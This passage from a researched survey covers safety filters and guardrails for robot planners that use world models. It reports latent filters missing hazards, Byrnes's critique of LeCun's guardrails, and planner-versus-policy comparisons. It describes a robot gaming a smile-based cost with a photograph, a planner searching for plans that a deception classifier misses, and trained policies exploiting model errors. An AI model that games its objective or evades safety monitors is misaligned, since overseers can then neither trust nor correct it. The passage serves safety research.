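| On a jointly trained latent state | 12% | 32% | 32% | 1% |
| On a separate safety encoder | 3% | 16% | 72% | 7% |

The planner's encoder received images of the block but retained almost no information about it. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state classified both scenes the same way in every pair. The filter with the separate encoder classified both correctly in 86% of pairs.

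All three filters met the 2% target overall, but two accepted far more than 2% of the hazards that the block caused. The other hazards were collisions with the maze's fixed walls, which a filter can predict from the ball's position and speed. A filter's overall failure rate can thus be low even when its rate for one kind of hazard is much higher. The calibration used random actions, and Mootz and colleagues have not yet extended the bound to actions that a planner proposes.

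*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves that this problem can be impossible to detect, by constructing a system whose latent model makes perfect predictions and always indicates safety while the physical state becomes arbitrarily unsafe. Similarly, if a robot's encoder keeps its position but discards its motor temperature, the position predictions can be perfect while the motor overheats, and no check on the latent state alone can detect the overheating. If the discarded part of the state tends to settle on its own, a certificate on the latent state can still hold for the real system, but it needs extra safety margins.

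### LeCun's guardrails and Byrnes's reply

Yann LeCun wants to build limits into the agent's objective. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes an agent that uses a world model to search for actions with a low predicted cost. The designers write one part of the cost, which stays fixed. Another part, the critic, is a trained network that estimates future costs. In later talks he has called the approach *objective-driven AI*, and he argues that such agents would be easier to control than systems like chatbots, which learn to output responses directly.

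The argument for building limits into a planner is that it can check every candidate plan against them at every decision, even in situations that never came up in training. A trained policy learns to respect a limit only from examples, and testing can't show that it will do so on inputs nobody tried. If a robot can measure its arm's speed and distance from a person, its planner can reject any plan that moves the arm too fast near someone, however high the predicted reward. People can also read the limits and change them. LeCun expects designers to improve guardrails gradually, much as engineers made jet engines reliable.

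Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in a 2023 essay, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He accepts that an agent of this kind might be controllable and kind, but only if someone solves the hard open problem of writing a cost function that would reliably make it care about people's welfare. The learned parts of the objective don't remove the difficulty.

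Suppose a household robot's cost is low whenever its camera detects smiling people. The robot could achieve this by being helpful or by looking at a photograph of a smiling crowd, and a critic trained on this cost would learn to predict a low cost for both. Designers could add a guardrail against deceiving people, but this would require a classifier for deception. The planner would then search for plans that the classifier misses, and a more capable planner would be better at finding them. Improving the safeguards gradually also depends on people noticing failures and surviving them.

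Much of the disagreement is about how much of the harm we care about can be expressed as limits on things a machine can measure. For temperatures, forces and distances, LeCun's argument is strong, and safe learning-based MPC shows how to put it into practice. Detecting spilled sweets already requires a learned classifier, and the resulting filter reduced accidents without eliminating them. Byrnes's objection is strongest for deception and manipulation, which are harder still to classify because people may disagree on how to label them and a single image rarely shows them.

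### Comparing a planner with a trained policy

A filter can guard a trained policy too, so the ability to add guardrails doesn't by itself favour planners. Nakamura and colleagues used the same filter for two trained policies and for a person steering by remote control. Planning also isn't safe by default. In the maze, almost half of the unfiltered planner's episodes ended in a collision, because matching its goal image didn't require avoiding contact. None of these experiments compares a planner with a policy that has the same world model, reward and filter, so they can't show which is safer.

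People can inspect a planner's plan before it acts. This helps most when the dynamics model is right and the reward is wrong, because the predicted images would show the robot driving off the edge and a person could stop it. It helps less when the dynamics model is wrong, because the predicted outcome of an adversarial plan usually looks normal, as Tian and colleagues found. Inspecting a worst-case prediction may be more useful. Cao and Bansal turned their filter's worst-case latent state back into an image, which showed a vase toppling that the ordinary prediction had left standing. A person still couldn't check every decision of a robot that acts 15 times per second.

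Designers can correct a known mistake in a planner's reward without retraining its dynamics model, while a policy trained on the same reward would usually need more training. But the planner can find any remaining error at every decision, including in situations that no one tested. A policy can exploit the same errors during training, but it stops searching for new ones once training ends.

Learned safety components are harder to replace. Nakamura and colleagues have to recompute the safety value function whenever they add a constraint. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this by training a filter on many constraints, each given as an image, so that a user can specify a new one while the robot is running. The filter depends on having learned which states count as similar to that image.

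A pure planner has no policy to generalise wrongly to new situations, but its models can still do so, as the M&M's bags showed. Adding a latent safety filter also brings back a trained policy, which takes over in an emergency. According to *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), such a policy, trained inside a world model, can exploit the model's errors and overestimate its own safety. A simple brake avoids this problem where stopping is safe. In the maze, the ball came to rest without touching anything afterwards in all 2,500 rollouts that Mootz and colleagues checked. But a robot that has already tipped a bag of sweets can't prevent the spill by holding still.
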